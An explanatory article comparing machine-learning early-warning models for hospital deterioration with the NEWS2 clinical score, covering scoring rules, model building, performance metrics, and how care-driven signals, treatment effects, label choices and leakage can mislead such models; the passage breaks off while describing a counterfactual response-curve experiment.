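# Machine-learning early-warning models and clinical scores: shortcut learning and tests of agreement

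## How NEWS2 and learned models judge a patient

An early-warning model is a rule or program that uses a hospital patient's current data to measure how likely the patient is to deteriorate. Deterioration means a worsening that leads to death, cardiac arrest or an unplanned move to intensive care. Hospitals use two broad kinds of model. Clinical scores, such as the UK's standard National Early Warning Score 2 (NEWS2), are fixed rules that give points for abnormal vital signs, and a nurse can calculate them by hand. Learned models are programs whose weights come from the records of past patients, and they can use laboratory results, nursing assessments, age and the time of day as well as vital signs.

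Learned models are built for that wider reach, but it creates a difficulty because a hospital record describes what staff did, ordered and suspected as well as the patient's body. A learned model may predict deterioration well from either kind of information, but the two are not equally useful to a nurse who wants to know whether a patient is getting worse. Telling which kind a prediction relies on requires knowing something about how each type of model produces its number.

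### Deterioration and its definitions

Wards measure vital signs every few hours because most patients who collapse deteriorate first. According to the research that *Monitoring Vital Signs* reviews, physiological decline is evident for six to eight hours before a cardiac arrest on a general ward, and the arrest often follows a slow fall in oxygen or blood pressure that nobody recognised or treated adequately. *Evaluation of the Modified Early Warning Score (MEWS) in In-Hospital Cardiac Arrest* reports 200,000 such arrests a year in the United States, with 10–12% of patients surviving, and notes that waiting for a marked decline, about 15 minutes beforehand, leaves too little time to act. The first early warning score appeared in 1997. *Early warning score validation methodologies and performance metrics* recounts that by 2007 NICE, which writes clinical guidelines for England, was recommending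 early warning systems for all adults in acute hospitals.

Patient records don't directly record deterioration, so researchers use recorded events as proxies, and the rate they report depends heavily on which events they choose. Edelson, Churpek and colleagues (2024), in *Early Warning Scores With and Without Artificial Intelligence*, counted a death on the ward, or a direct transfer from ward to intensive care, within 24 hours of a score. Such an event occurred in 4.6% of the 362,926 hospital stays they studied. *Prognosis and Risk Factors for Deterioration in Patients* used a looser definition, based on the normal ranges of individual vital signs, and reported that 31% of emergency patients who arrived with normal readings deteriorated within a day. It cites earlier studies with rates from 1.7% to 56.5%. Gerry, Bonnici and colleagues (2020) reviewed 95 articles in *Early warning scores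 for detecting deterioration in adult hospital patients* and found that death was the most common choice of outcome.

Some of these choices make the definition of deterioration depend on what the hospital does. MeSH, a standard medical vocabulary, defines clinical deterioration as a progression of disease that activates the rapid response team, the on-call group that attends patients in sudden trouble. *Development and validation of the early warning system scores ontology* objects that a patient can deteriorate where no such team exists. The objection applies less strongly to transfer to intensive care, which depends on staff judgement and on whether a bed is free, so a model fitted to that outcome partly predicts what staff will do.

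### The NEWS2 rules

The Royal College of Physicians, a professional body for hospital doctors, launched the original NEWS in 2012 and revised it in December 2017. The points in the table come from its report on the revision, *National Early Warning Score (NEWS) 2* (2017). The college's current web page, *The National Early Warning Score*, still lists NEWS2 as the latest version. Normal readings are in the middle column. For signs that can be abnormal in both directions, low readings are to the left and high readings to the right.

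| Measurement | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Respiratory rate (per minute) | ≤8 | | 9–11 | 12–20 | | 21–24 | ≥25 |
| Oxygen saturation, scale 1 (%) | ≤91 | 92–93 | 94–95 | ≥96 | | | |
| Oxygen saturation, scale 2 (%) | ≤83 | 84–85 | 86–87 | 88–92, or ≥93 on air | 93–94 on oxygen | 95–96 on oxygen | ≥97 on oxygen |
| Air or supplemental oxygen | | Oxygen | | Air | | | |
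| Systolic blood pressure (mmHg) | ≤90 | 91–100 | 101–110 | 111–219 | | | ≥220 |
| Pulse (per minute) | ≤40 | | 41–50 | 51–90 | 91–110 | 111–130 | ≥131 |
| Consciousness | | | | Alert | | | Newly confused, or responds only to voice, only to pain, or not at all |
| Temperature (°C) | ≤35 | | 35.1–36 | 36.1–38 | 38.1–39 | ≥39.1 | |

NEWS2 scores each patient's oxygen saturation on one of two scales. Scale 1 is the default, and scale 2 is for patients in whom a blood gas test has confirmed hypercapnic respiratory failure. In this condition, usually due to chronic lung disease, carbon dioxide builds up in the blood, and too much oxygen makes the buildup worse. These patients have a target saturation of 88–92%, so scale 2 gives points for a low reading and, if the patient is on supplemental oxygen, for a high one too. A patient at 90% on supplemental oxygen scores 5 points on scale 1 (3 for the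 saturation, 2 for the oxygen) but 2 points on scale 2.

The total runs from 0 to 20 and determines the response. At 0, staff repeat the observations at least every 12 hours. At 1–4, a registered nurse assesses the patient, and staff repeat the observations every four to six hours. At 5 or 6, the patient needs urgent review by a clinician competent in acute illness, with observations at least hourly. At 7 or more, the patient needs emergency assessment by a team with critical care skills, continuous monitoring and usually a move to a higher-dependency area. A score of 3 on any single measurement also prompts an urgent review by a ward doctor, whatever the total. In the 2012 version, a single 3 ranked equally with a total of 5. The Royal College of Physicians demoted it after an analysis of a large patient dataset showed that escalating care on single 3s would add 40% to the workload and detect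 only 3% more adverse outcomes. These thresholds are defaults, and the college's *NEWS2 Additional implementation guidance* allows an individualised trigger score in a patient's plan.

Suppose a patient is alert (0 points) and breathing air (0), with a respiratory rate of 22 breaths a minute (2), an oxygen saturation of 94% on scale 1 (1), a systolic pressure of 105 (1), a pulse of 112 (2) and a temperature of 38.4 °C (1). The total is 7, the threshold for an emergency response, although no single reading scores 3 and several are only just outside the normal range. The main argument for adding up the points is that the total can detect combinations like this. According to the college's report, a total of 12, which carries a very high risk, is possible without any single 3.

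For most vital signs, NEWS2 gives more points at both extremes because, for example, a very slow pulse is as worrying as a very fast one. The maximum can differ between the two extremes, so a low temperature can score 3 points but a high temperature only 2. Systolic pressure scores 0 across a wide range, from 111 to 219 mmHg. These properties matter for any comparison with a learned model.

NEWS2 also scores each reading independently and adds up the points. If the example patient's pulse drops from 112 to 108 beats a minute, the total falls from 7 to 6, and it would fall by one point whatever the other readings were. Fever tends to raise the pulse, but NEWS2 gives points for both even if the fever explains the fast pulse. The points change in steps, so a rise from 110 to 111 beats a minute adds a point, but a further rise to 130 adds none.

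A NEWS2 total depends only on the current set of readings, so a patient who has climbed from 3 to 7 since the morning has the same score as one who has come down from 10 to 7. The Royal College of Physicians tells staff to follow the trend themselves by comparing totals across the chart. NEWS2 also records supplemental oxygen only as yes or no, regardless of the amount. During the COVID-19 pandemic, the college warned that a patient's need for oxygen could rise rapidly with no significant increase in the score, and told staff to escalate any such rise themselves.

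To set the weights, the college's development group reviewed the scores already in use and an analysis of a large hospital database, then made adjustments based on its members' clinical opinion. It wanted a score simple enough for every ward and ambulance in the country, and it prioritised standardisation over fine-tuning. It considered including age but left it out, partly because the relation between age and the body's response to acute illness is complicated.

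### How a learned model is made

A learned model replaces the committee's weights with weights fitted to records. eCARTv5, a model that the US Food and Drug Administration has cleared for use on hospital wards, makes a good worked example because Churpek, Carey and colleagues (2025), in *Multicenter Development and Prospective Validation of eCARTv5*, describe each step. (Their affiliations include AgileMD, the company that obtained the clearance.)

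The team began with 97 inputs, including vital signs, laboratory results, age, body mass index, the time of day, and nursing records such as the Braden scale, which rates the risk of pressure sores. Some inputs summarise the recent past, such as the highest respiratory rate in the previous 24 hours, so the model has access to history that NEWS2 lacks. The team filled gaps in the records with the most recent earlier value where one existed. They carried lactate and blood gas values forward for only 24 hours, because those results change quickly and doctors tend to order the tests only for patients who are already deteriorating. Clinical scores also have to handle missing readings. *Enhancing prediction of inpatient deterioration by combining clinical and nurse concern features* describes giving a missing reading zero points, to imitate nurses adding up a chart by hand, which treats an unmeasured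 sign as normal.

The next step is to give each moment in the record an outcome label, a yes or no for whether the outcome occurs within a set time window. For eCARTv5, the outcome was death on the ward or transfer from the ward to intensive care. To fit the model, the team cut each stay into eight-hour blocks and paired the data at the start of each block with whether the outcome occurred within it. The blocks kept sicker patients, whom nurses measure more often, from having a disproportionate influence on the weights. For testing, the team used every new observation and a 24-hour window. They could not separate unexpected transfers to intensive care from planned ones, so the label probably counted some planned transfers as deteriorations.

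Fitting means adjusting the model until its outputs match the labels as closely as possible. Churpek and colleagues did this with data from 901,491 admissions to seven Illinois hospitals. Because deterioration is rare, they discarded enough uneventful examples to make the two outcomes equally common in the training data. They tuned the settings by cross-validation, splitting the data into five parts, fitting the model on four and checking it on the fifth, then repeating this until each part had been used for checking. They then ran the more important test, on 1.8 million admissions to 21 hospitals in other states.

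The last step is to set thresholds for alerts. The team rescaled the model's output to run from 0 to 100 and set the thresholds at 93 for moderate risk and 97 for high risk. In the main test, 9.0% of the observations that scored 93 or more preceded a deterioration within 24 hours, so a score of 93 does not mean a 93% chance of deterioration.

Model families differ mainly in which relationships between inputs and risk they can fit. Logistic regression is the most similar to NEWS2, since both add up a contribution from each input. It multiplies each input by a weight learned from data, adds the results to get a sum *z*, and converts *z* to a risk with the formula 1 / (1 + e^−*z*). Anyone can read the weights. In its plain form, logistic regression assumes that risk moves in one direction as an input rises, so a modeller has to specify by hand when both low and high values are dangerous.

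Boosted trees, the type of model used in eCARTv5, consist of hundreds of small decision trees fitted in sequence, each correcting the errors of those before it. They produce thresholds and two-sided curves without anyone specifying them, and the effect of one input can depend on another, so a pulse of 112 might count for more in a patient with low blood pressure than in one with a fever. Neural networks pass the inputs through layers of weighted sums, and some designs process a patient's readings hour by hour and carry a running summary forward. *Machine Learning–Based Early Warning Systems for Clinical Deterioration*, a scoping review, says that learned models, unlike points-based scores, can use trends and relationships among vital signs. Learned models are also harder to interpret, and Churpek and colleagues list this difficulty with boosted trees among their study's limitations.

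### Measuring how well a model predicts

Suppose a hospital records 1,000 sets of observations, and the patient deteriorates within 24 hours after 20 of them. A model alerts on 60 sets, including 10 of those 20.

Sensitivity is the share of sets followed by deterioration on which the model alerted, here 10 out of 20, or 50%. Positive predictive value is the share of alerts that were followed by deterioration, here 10 out of 60, or 17%. Specificity is the share of uneventful sets on which the model did not alert, here 930 out of 980, or 95%. If deterioration were twice as common on another ward, at 40 sets in 1,000, the same model with the same sensitivity and specificity would produce 20 correct alerts and about 49 false ones. Its positive predictive value would rise to 29% even though the model had not improved. Positive predictive values from different hospitals are therefore hard to compare.

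The AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) does not require a threshold. Pairing each of the 20 sets that preceded a deterioration with each of the 980 that did not gives 19,600 pairs. If the model assigns the higher risk to the set that preceded a deterioration in 15,680 of these pairs, the AUROC is 0.80. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.

Calibration is how closely predicted risks match observed rates. If the model assigns a 5% risk to each of 200 sets of observations, about 10 deteriorations should follow. If only 5 do, the model has predicted twice the actual risk. The AUROC would not reveal this, because halving every predicted risk would not change how the model ranks them. For eCARTv5, predicted and observed rates agreed closely at low scores, but the model underpredicted risk at high ones. *Early warning score validation methodologies and performance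 metrics* notes that a points score "is not a direct estimate of risk", so the calibration of a NEWS2 total cannot be assessed until someone attaches a risk to it.

A score's measured sensitivity depends on what researchers count as well as on the formula. Edelson and colleagues applied the original NEWS, with its threshold of 5, to ward patients at seven US hospital campuses. Sensitivity was 51.5% when counted by observation, but when counted by hospital stay, 84.2% of the stays with a deterioration had reached a score of 5 beforehand. The second figure is higher because a patient has many chances to reach the threshold during a stay. Patients who never deteriorate also have many chances, and 31.8% of all stays triggered an alert.

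Comparing AUROCs also shows roughly how much the choice of model family matters. *Multimodal Deep Learning for Early Prediction of Patient Deterioration in the ICU* (Sadanandan, 2026) compares several kinds of model fitted to one intensive care database to predict death, the start of mechanical ventilation or the start of drugs that support blood pressure, all within 24 hours. Logistic regression reached 0.717, boosted trees 0.749 and a neural network using the same sort of structured data 0.760. Adding radiology reports to the network raised its AUROC to 0.786. The study kept all of a patient's stays in the same portion of the data, so no patient in the test set was also used for training. However, the paper reports 5.7 million hourly samples, while sampling 74,822 stays from hour 6 to hour 48 would give at most 3.2 million. The ordering of the models is plausible, but the exact differences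 between their AUROCs are less reliable.

### Prediction, response and agreement

Someone who asks whether a learned model judges patients like a clinician may be asking whether it predicts the outcome, whether its output responds sensibly to physiology, or whether it agrees with an established score. Readers often take a study that tests one of these as evidence of another.

If a learned model also alerts for the earlier patient with a NEWS2 total of 7, the shared alert does not show why the model's output is high. The output might be high because of the pulse and breathing rate, or because a doctor ordered blood tests in the middle of the night. Relying on the test order would mean using a shortcut, a pattern that predicts the outcome in the training records but fails when the circumstances that produced it change. A model that depends on shortcuts can still have a high AUROC on records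 from hospitals with similar habits.

Disagreement is as ambiguous as agreement. If the same patient had scored 10 six hours earlier and was recovering, a model with access to the trend might reasonably give a lower risk than a score of 7 alone suggests. A high rate of agreement can also mean very little. In the data of Edelson and colleagues, only 6.0% of observations reached a NEWS of 5, so a program that never alerted would have agreed with the score on 94% of observations.

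We can test whether a model responds to changes in a patient's record as clinicians would expect, but hospital data can't settle whether it reasons the way a doctor does. When the patient's physiology changes, the model's output should change in the direction clinicians would expect, and by roughly the amount. It should hold steady when only an irrelevant detail of the record changes. If the example patient's respiratory rate rises from 22 to 28, the predicted risk should go up. If the temperature drops from 38.4 °C to 34.5 °C, the risk should not fall as though the fever had resolved. If only the hour of the readings changes, the risk should barely move unless someone can explain why the hour matters to the patient's body. "Clinical reasoning" in this sense is a pattern of responses, and a model can have it for some vital signs and lack it for others.

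Such a test needs a statement of what clinicians expect, and NEWS2 is convenient because it is explicit, public and familiar to staff. The first physiological change above raises its total from 7 to 8, and the second from 7 to 9. But NEWS2 is an agreed rule, not a record of the truth about patients. The Royal College of Physicians says it should aid clinical assessment, not replace competent judgement. The College also says it should not be used for children under 16 or pregnant women, and advises caution in patients with spinal cord injury. *Modifications to the National Early Warning Score 2* (Riccalton, Threlfall and colleagues, 2025) lists its reliance on "normal" physiological values among its known limitations.

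The scoring rule also changed in December 2017, when NEWS2 replaced NEWS. Before then, a patient who was awake but newly confused could count as alert and score 0 for consciousness; the same patient now scores 3. A learned model that rated new confusion as high-risk in 2016 would have disagreed with NEWS on this point but agreed with NEWS2.

Computing NEWS2 from stored records takes some guesswork, because a clinician chooses between the two saturation scales at the time. Churpek and colleagues avoided the problem by comparing eCARTv5 with the original NEWS. Edelson and colleagues approximated the clinician's choice by switching a patient to scale 2 for the rest of the stay once a blood test showed raised carbon dioxide while the patient was on oxygen.

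## How hospital records can teach a model the wrong lesson

Developers fit a learned model by adjusting its weights to make its average error on past records as small as possible. A common measure of error is logarithmic loss. If the model predicts a risk *p* for a patient, the penalty is −ln *p* when the patient deteriorates and −ln(1 − *p*) when the patient does not. The penalty for a deterioration is 0.69 if the predicted risk was 50% and 3.00 if it was 5%.

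The penalty depends only on the predicted risk and the outcome, not on where an input came from. Training gives weight to a fast pulse if doing so lowers the average penalty, and the same is true of a doctor's order for a blood test. Yang, Jiao and colleagues (2026) write in *When Clinical Judgment Becomes a Predictive Shortcut* that this kind of training "does not distinguish patient-state clues from existing clinical judgment". Which inputs a model relies on therefore depends on how well they predict outcomes in the records and, for some kinds of model, on how easy they are to use.

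### The preference for simple patterns

Neural networks tend to fit simple patterns rather than complicated ones, which researchers call simplicity bias. *A Modern Look at Simplicity Bias in Image Classification Tasks* (2025) describes this bias as generally good for performance on new data. It becomes a problem when the simple pattern is the unreliable one. Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, give the example of telling white swans from bears. A classifier that uses only colour will be right about most pictures but wrong about polar bears, while one that uses shape could be right about nearly all of them.

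Shah and colleagues built datasets in which a simple feature and a complex one both predicted the label perfectly. They counted a feature as simpler if the boundary between the two classes could be drawn with fewer straight pieces. In one dataset, each image was a handwritten digit stacked with a photograph, and a zero always came with a car and a one with a truck. After training networks on these images, they shuffled either the digits or the photographs among the test examples. The networks did no better than guessing when the digits were shuffled, but shuffling the photographs changed nothing, so the networks had ignored the photographs. In synthetic data, networks relied on the simplest feature even when it could give at most 95% accuracy and the complex features could give 100%.

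None of this data came from a hospital, and Shah and colleagues only conjecture that their results apply more widely. Later work suggests that the bias and its effects depend on the network and the data. Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023), in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, rigorously established the bias for one small class of network. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (2023) found that nonlinear networks can favor a feature that is easier to pick up over one that predicts better, though its theory predicts no such bias in a linear network. In *To Use or not to Use Muon* (2026), the same bias helped when a misleading pixel in an image was faint and hurt when it was bright. Changes to training can also reduce the neglect of complex features. Yunis (2026), in *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks*, trained networks on the digit-and-photograph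 images in successive rounds, and the later rounds captured much more of the photographs. Similar efforts to diversify what language models learn brought no gain over ordinary ensembles.

The amount of data matters too. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, propose that a network behaves as though it were minimising

complexity of the pattern + *N* × average excess error,

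where *N* is the number of training examples. With few examples the first term dominates and a crude shortcut wins. With more, the errors add up and a better but more complex pattern becomes worth its cost. They tested this on images of digits that also carried a misleading colour or a set of watermarks specific to each source of data. Networks moved from colour to the shape of the digit as the data grew, but where watermarks were available, still more data moved them from shape to watermarks. The predicted and observed switching points correlated at 0.976. If hospital models behave the same way, a very large dataset could remove crude shortcuts and still leave enough examples to learn each hospital's habits.

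A recorded order is a very simple input because it is either present or absent, whereas the danger of a blood pressure reading depends on the patient's usual pressure, medication and recent trend. Simplicity bias could therefore plausibly push networks towards traces of care such as orders, though these experiments don't show it. Boosted trees can use an order with a single split. Traces of care also often predict well, so even a model with no simplicity bias could still learn to use them.

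### Clinicians' actions as inputs

A patient looks unwell, and a worried nurse or doctor orders a test. The order enters the record, where the model can use it as a sign of that worry.

Suppose a hospital has 1,000 patients, of whom 100 are deteriorating. Staff order a lactate test for 80 of those 100 and for 90 of the other 900. Lactate builds up in the blood when tissues are short of oxygen.

| | Deteriorating | Not deteriorating | Share deteriorating |
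|---|---|---|---|
| Lactate ordered | 80 | 90 | 47% |
| Lactate not ordered | 20 | 810 | 2.4% |

A model whose only input is whether the order exists has an AUROC of 0.85, although it has no information about anyone's body. Pairing each deteriorating patient with each of the others gives 90,000 pairs. In 64,800 of them (80 × 810), only the deteriorating patient has an order, so the model ranks the pair correctly. In 23,400, both patients have an order or neither does, and each tie counts as half. The AUROC is therefore (64,800 + 11,700) / 90,000 = 0.85. Compared with giving every patient the average risk of 10%, using the order cuts the average logarithmic loss from 0.325 to 0.212, so training will favour it strongly. Before staff have ordered anything, the model gives all 1,000 patients the same score, so every pair is a tie and the AUROC is 0.5.

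Agniel, Kohane and Weber (2018), in *Biases in electronic health record data*, studied 272 common laboratory tests in the records of 669,452 patients at two Boston hospitals. For 233 of them, whether the test was ordered was associated with whether the patient survived three years. They compared the timing of orders with the test results for 174 tests, and timing predicted survival more accurately for 118 of them. Ordering patterns are therefore informative, but the study does not show how much they help a ward model predict deterioration within a day, because it measured three-year survival.

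Timing is informative because hospitals have routines. *Using routinely collected clinical data for circadian medicine* explains that staff collect most blood samples in the early morning, so that results are ready for the ward round, and that a sample at another hour often means someone was worried. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020) describes an example with creatinine, a blood test of kidney function. Acute kidney injury was about equally common at all hours, but staff took far more creatinine samples between midnight and 6 a.m. Kidney injury was therefore more common among patients sampled later in the day. A model fitted to those samples could learn to treat daytime itself as a risk factor for kidney injury. Time of day is one of eCARTv5's inputs, and a model can use it to capture either real daily rhythms in the body or the hospital's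 timetable.

The amount of data in a record is another trace. In *Hidden in plain sight*, Rusanov, Weiskopf and colleagues (2014) compared patients by the grade of overall health that anaesthetists assign before a procedure. Patients in grade four, who have severe disease, had laboratory results on about five times as many days as healthy patients. Staff also check vital signs more often as a patient's NEWS2 total rises, so the number of readings in a chart reflects how worried they already were.

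These signals are reliable only while clinicians' ordering habits stay the same. If a second hospital tests lactate in every patient on admission, a model fitted at the first will give all 1,000 of them a 47% risk, and its AUROC will be 0.5. Yang and colleagues construct a subtler case, in which the chance of a problem is 90% when one group of clinicians places an order and 60% when another does. A model fitted to an equal mixture of the two groups predicts 75% for both. Because both groups order at the same rate, a hospital that monitored only the number of orders would miss the difference.

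Comparing results across hospitals cannot show whether a model has learned biology or habits of care. In *The Dark Matter of Clinical Data*, Shahin, Chaisutyakorn and colleagues (2026) imagine two hospitals where a computer flag detects sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection, with the same 10% error rate. At both, 80% of patients with sepsis die, as do 20% of other patients. If 30% of patients have sepsis at the first hospital and 70% at the second, mortality among flagged patients is 67.6% at the first and 77.3% at the second. The biology is the same at both hospitals, but two hospitals with similar patients and different care could produce exactly the same records. Shahin and colleagues also prove that equal results at every site do not establish a shared biology.

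### Treatment that hides danger

The outcome in a patient's record is the outcome after treatment. Suppose that low blood pressure would kill 40% of patients if untreated, but staff know the danger and respond promptly, which cuts mortality to 10%. Among patients with normal pressure, 12% die of other causes. A model fitted to these records learns that low pressure is protective, because patients who had it died less often. The same reversal once appeared in real data on pneumonia patients, where those with asthma had lower mortality because their doctors treated them more aggressively.

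The 10% forecast is correct for patients who will receive the usual prompt care. It becomes dangerous when staff use it to decide who gets that care. If they took the low score as a reason to wait, mortality in this group would return towards 40%. Yang and colleagues class this as a causal problem, separate from the use of clinicians' actions as inputs, because the recorded outcomes reflect the mix of treatments that patients actually received.

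The reversal depends on how reliable the care is. If only 80 of the 100 patients with low pressure get prompt treatment, 8 of those 80 die and 8 of the other 20 die. Mortality is then 16%, and low pressure looks dangerous again. In this example, low pressure looks protective only if more than about 93% of the patients who have it are treated promptly. The records of a hospital that treats low pressure well can therefore be more misleading than those of a hospital that treats it badly. Adding treatment as an input helps only if the records include enough comparable untreated patients, and there may be almost none when the emergency is obvious.

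How exposed a model is to this problem also depends on the outcome it predicts. A model that predicts only death is fully exposed. If the outcome also includes transfer to intensive care, as in eCARTv5, a patient saved by the transfer still counts as having deteriorated, so the data still reflect the danger. But the label then depends on a staff decision. NEWS2 avoids the reversal because its points are fixed, so a systolic pressure of 90 or less scores 3 however well the hospital treats it.

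### Rare readings and missing ones

Training minimises the average loss, so a mistake about a rare reading has very little effect. Suppose one set of observations in 2,000 includes a temperature of 35 °C or below, the true risk for those patients is 20%, and the model predicts 5%. This error raises the average logarithmic loss by about 0.00007. Ignoring the lactate order in the earlier example would raise it by 0.11, about 1,600 times as much. The model will therefore learn to use the lactate order long before it corrects the fourfold underestimate for very cold patients, even though a nurse would find that underestimate alarming.

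With so few examples, a model's predictions at the extremes often depend more on the model's form than on the patients. A plain logistic regression that has learned from many fevers that risk rises with temperature will predict a lower risk for a patient at 34.5 °C than for one at 37 °C. The eCARTv5 team balanced deteriorations against uneventful examples in training, but balancing outcomes does not make unusual readings common.

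Missing values also cause problems because developers often fill them in as normal. In the lactate example, 830 patients have no result. Suppose 50 of the 170 tested patients have a normal result and 10 of those 50 deteriorate, a risk of 20%. If the developers also give the 830 untested patients a normal value, the "normal lactate" group grows to 880 patients with 30 deteriorations, a risk of 3.4%. A patient who worried staff enough to prompt a test, and whose result was normal, now looks nearly as safe as an untested patient.

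Marking the value as missing avoids this confusion but again reveals whether the test was ordered. If a developer stores an unmeasured lactate as −1, the lactate column records who had the test. Shahin and colleagues show that no other coding avoids the problem. Keeping only tested patients leaves no variation in ordering to study, and filling in values makes the apparent contribution of ordering depend on the filling rule. *Routine laboratory trajectories predict organ-level complications in cancer* reports that the pattern of measurement remained partly accessible to the prediction model even after a neural network filled in the missing values.

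Nobody knows what the untested patients' lactate was, and staff chose whom to test partly by guessing it. Shahin and colleagues construct two sets of untested patients that fit the same recorded data equally well. In one, the lactate level and the test order together carry 0.247 bits of information about the outcome, and in the other they carry 0.556. More records of the same kind would not show which set is right, but measuring every patient's lactate would. This is a reason to build models on routinely measured vital signs where possible.

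### Labels that depend on care

Models are trained as if their labels were true, and care can shape the labels too. Sepsis is the best-documented example. Many sepsis models use a label based on Sepsis-3, a consensus definition that requires both suspected infection and organ dysfunction. As *Evaluating the impact of common clinical confounders* describes, researchers working from records infer that infection was suspected if a clinician ordered a blood culture (a test for bacteria in the blood) and the patient received antibiotics within a set period. They measure organ dysfunction by a worsening score based partly on laboratory tests.

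A patient whom nobody suspects of infection cannot receive the sepsis label, so if that patient has sepsis, the training data count them as not having it. A blood culture order predicts the label partly because it is one of the criteria for it, so a model can score well by detecting that staff have begun taking the steps the label requires.

The onset time in the label can also be late. Weissman, Hubbard and colleagues (2025), in *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment*, surveyed 153 clinicians at three medical centres, using written cases based on eight real patients with sepsis. On average, the clinicians would have started antibiotics 7.0 hours before the Sepsis-3 onset time (95% confidence interval 5.3 to 8.8 hours). Eight cases is a small sample, and clinicians may act sooner when reading a case summary than when looking after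 a full ward. But with a gap that large, a model can predict the official onset hours ahead and still prompt treatment later than a clinician would have started it.

Some developers move the label earlier so that the model learns to warn sooner. *Early Sepsis Detection Using Heterogeneous Structured ICU Data with Explainable Deep Learning* uses a public dataset that marks patients as positive from six hours before their estimated onset. If the survey's average held for those patients, clinicians would have started antibiotics seven hours before onset, so even a model that reproduced the shifted label perfectly would flag patients an hour after treatment began.

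General deterioration models have a milder version of this problem when the outcome they predict includes transfer to intensive care. If staff tend to transfer one group of patients late, a model trained on those transfers can learn the same delay.

### Leakage

Leakage occurs when a model uses information that would not have been available at the time of prediction. Diagnosis codes are a frequent cause. Hospitals assign them largely for billing and finalise them after discharge, so a model that uses a stay's codes to predict an event during that stay is using information finalised after the event.

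In *Diagnostic Codes in AI Prediction Models and Label Leakage*, Ramadan, Liu and colleagues (2025) measured how much this can inflate results. Using 422,534 admissions from MIMIC-IV, a public database from a Boston hospital, they fitted three types of model to predict death in hospital from diagnosis codes alone. The models' AUROCs were between 0.971 and 0.976. Codes for cardiac arrest, brain death and palliative care were among those most strongly associated with death. One model also relied heavily on a code for a superficial eye injury, perhaps because staff record such minor problems only when a patient has nothing worse.

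Ramadan and colleagues reviewed 92 well-cited studies that used MIMIC data to predict an event within the same admission, and found that 37 (40.2%) included diagnosis codes from that admission. The database's documentation warns against this. Flags that mark a condition as present on admission don't solve the problem, because coders add them afterwards too. Ramadan and colleagues recommend fixing the moment of prediction in advance and using only data that the record system had stored by then.

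That check catches leakage but not a model's use of clinicians' actions. Suppose a doctor orders a lactate test at 14:00, the model produces a score at 14:05, and the patient goes to intensive care at 20:00. The check would rule out a cardiac arrest code added after discharge, but it would allow the lactate order, which was in the record five minutes before the prediction. A developer could accurately report that the model used no future information and gave almost six hours' warning. But the doctor was already worried at 14:00, and a prediction made at 13:55 could not have used the order.

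To prove that this can happen, Yang and colleagues construct an extreme case. Clinicians identify every patient who will have a complication and act on it, and the model repeats each action as an alert. The model's AUROC is 1 and its alerts can precede the complication by any length of time, but every alert comes after the clinicians' response. The time between an alert and the complication therefore doesn't show whether the model alerted before the staff responded.

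### When a care signal is a shortcut

Signs of care can still be legitimate inputs to a model. A nurse's concern, for example, is real information about the patient. *Nurses' worry or concern and early recognition of deteriorating patients*, a systematic review (Douw, Schoonhoven and colleagues, 2015), reports that nurses often recognise deterioration through intuition rather than routine vital signs. *Healthcare Process Modeling to Phenotype Clinician Behaviors* cites evidence that staff are right to act on a nurse's worry even before the patient's physiology changes, and notes that other staff rarely view the comments in which nurses record it.

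The CONCERN early-warning model uses this information deliberately and openly, because its purpose is to convey nurses' judgement. Its trial protocol, *The Communicating Narrative Concerns Entered by Registered Nurses (CONCERN) Clinical Decision Support*, describes how the model treats patterns in nursing documentation as signs that nurses are watching a patient more closely, and passes the resulting risk on to the whole team. NEWS2 also counts an action by staff, giving 2 points for supplemental oxygen.

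Whether a care signal is a shortcut therefore depends on what the hospital wants the model to do. In the lactate example, a list of 170 patients, 47% of whom are deteriorating, would be very useful to an outreach nurse who covers all 1,000 patients and has not heard about the orders. The order does not help a doctor decide which of those 170 to see first, because all of them have one. The model would mislead a hospital that wants to find patients whom staff have missed, because it puts the 20 deteriorating patients without an order in its lowest-risk group, with a predicted risk of 2.4%.

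Yang and colleagues reach the same position formally, showing that data on clinicians' actions can improve a model's predictions of the outcome without adding to what the clinicians already know. Using these data becomes a shortcut only when someone claims that the model works before clinicians have recognised the problem. Their proposed evaluation framework tests that claim directly, as does *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues, 2024). Models also differ in how much they depend on clinicians' actions. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* found only a small drop in performance when it judged a newer model against signs of clinician recognition.

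The argument for using care signals is weakest where the model might change the care. If staff trust the lactate model enough to wait for its alert before ordering a test, they will stop placing the orders that its alerts depend on. CONCERN has a similar weakness if nurses document less because they expect the software to detect problems. A model based on a patient's breathing rate and blood pressure can also lose accuracy when treatment changes, but it does not lose its inputs when staff become less worried.

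## Experiments with constructed patients

Real records rarely contain two patients who differ only in how fast they breathe. A researcher can construct such a pair by copying a real record and changing the respiratory rate, then run the model on both versions. If everything else is the same, including the test orders and nursing notes, only the respiratory rate can explain a difference between the two predictions. Repeating this across a range of rates gives a response curve, which plots the model's output against one vital sign. As long as the constructed patients are plausible, this directly tests whether the model responds to physiology in the direction clinicians expect.

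Pias, Afrose and colleagues ran such a test on a large scale in *Low responsiveness of machine learning models to critical or deteriorating health conditions* (2025). Their main models used the first 48 hours of data to predict whether a patient in intensive care would die in hospital. This task differs from predicting deterioration on a ward, but it relies on many of the same vital signs.

### How the experiment worked

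The team trained models on two public databases. MIMIC-III supplied 21,139 intensive care stays in Boston, 13.2% of which ended in death. eICU, which covers many hospitals, supplied 30,681 stays, 11.5% of which ended in death.

Three models trained on MIMIC-III went through the full set of tests. The logistic regression used 714 summary figures, such as the mean, minimum and maximum of each of 17 variables over different parts of the stay. The LSTM, a long short-term memory neural network, processed the readings hour by hour. The channel-wise LSTM handled each variable separately before combining the results, and had about 20 times as many weights as the LSTM. A predicted risk of death counted as an alert if it exceeded a threshold, which was 0.22 in the main tests.

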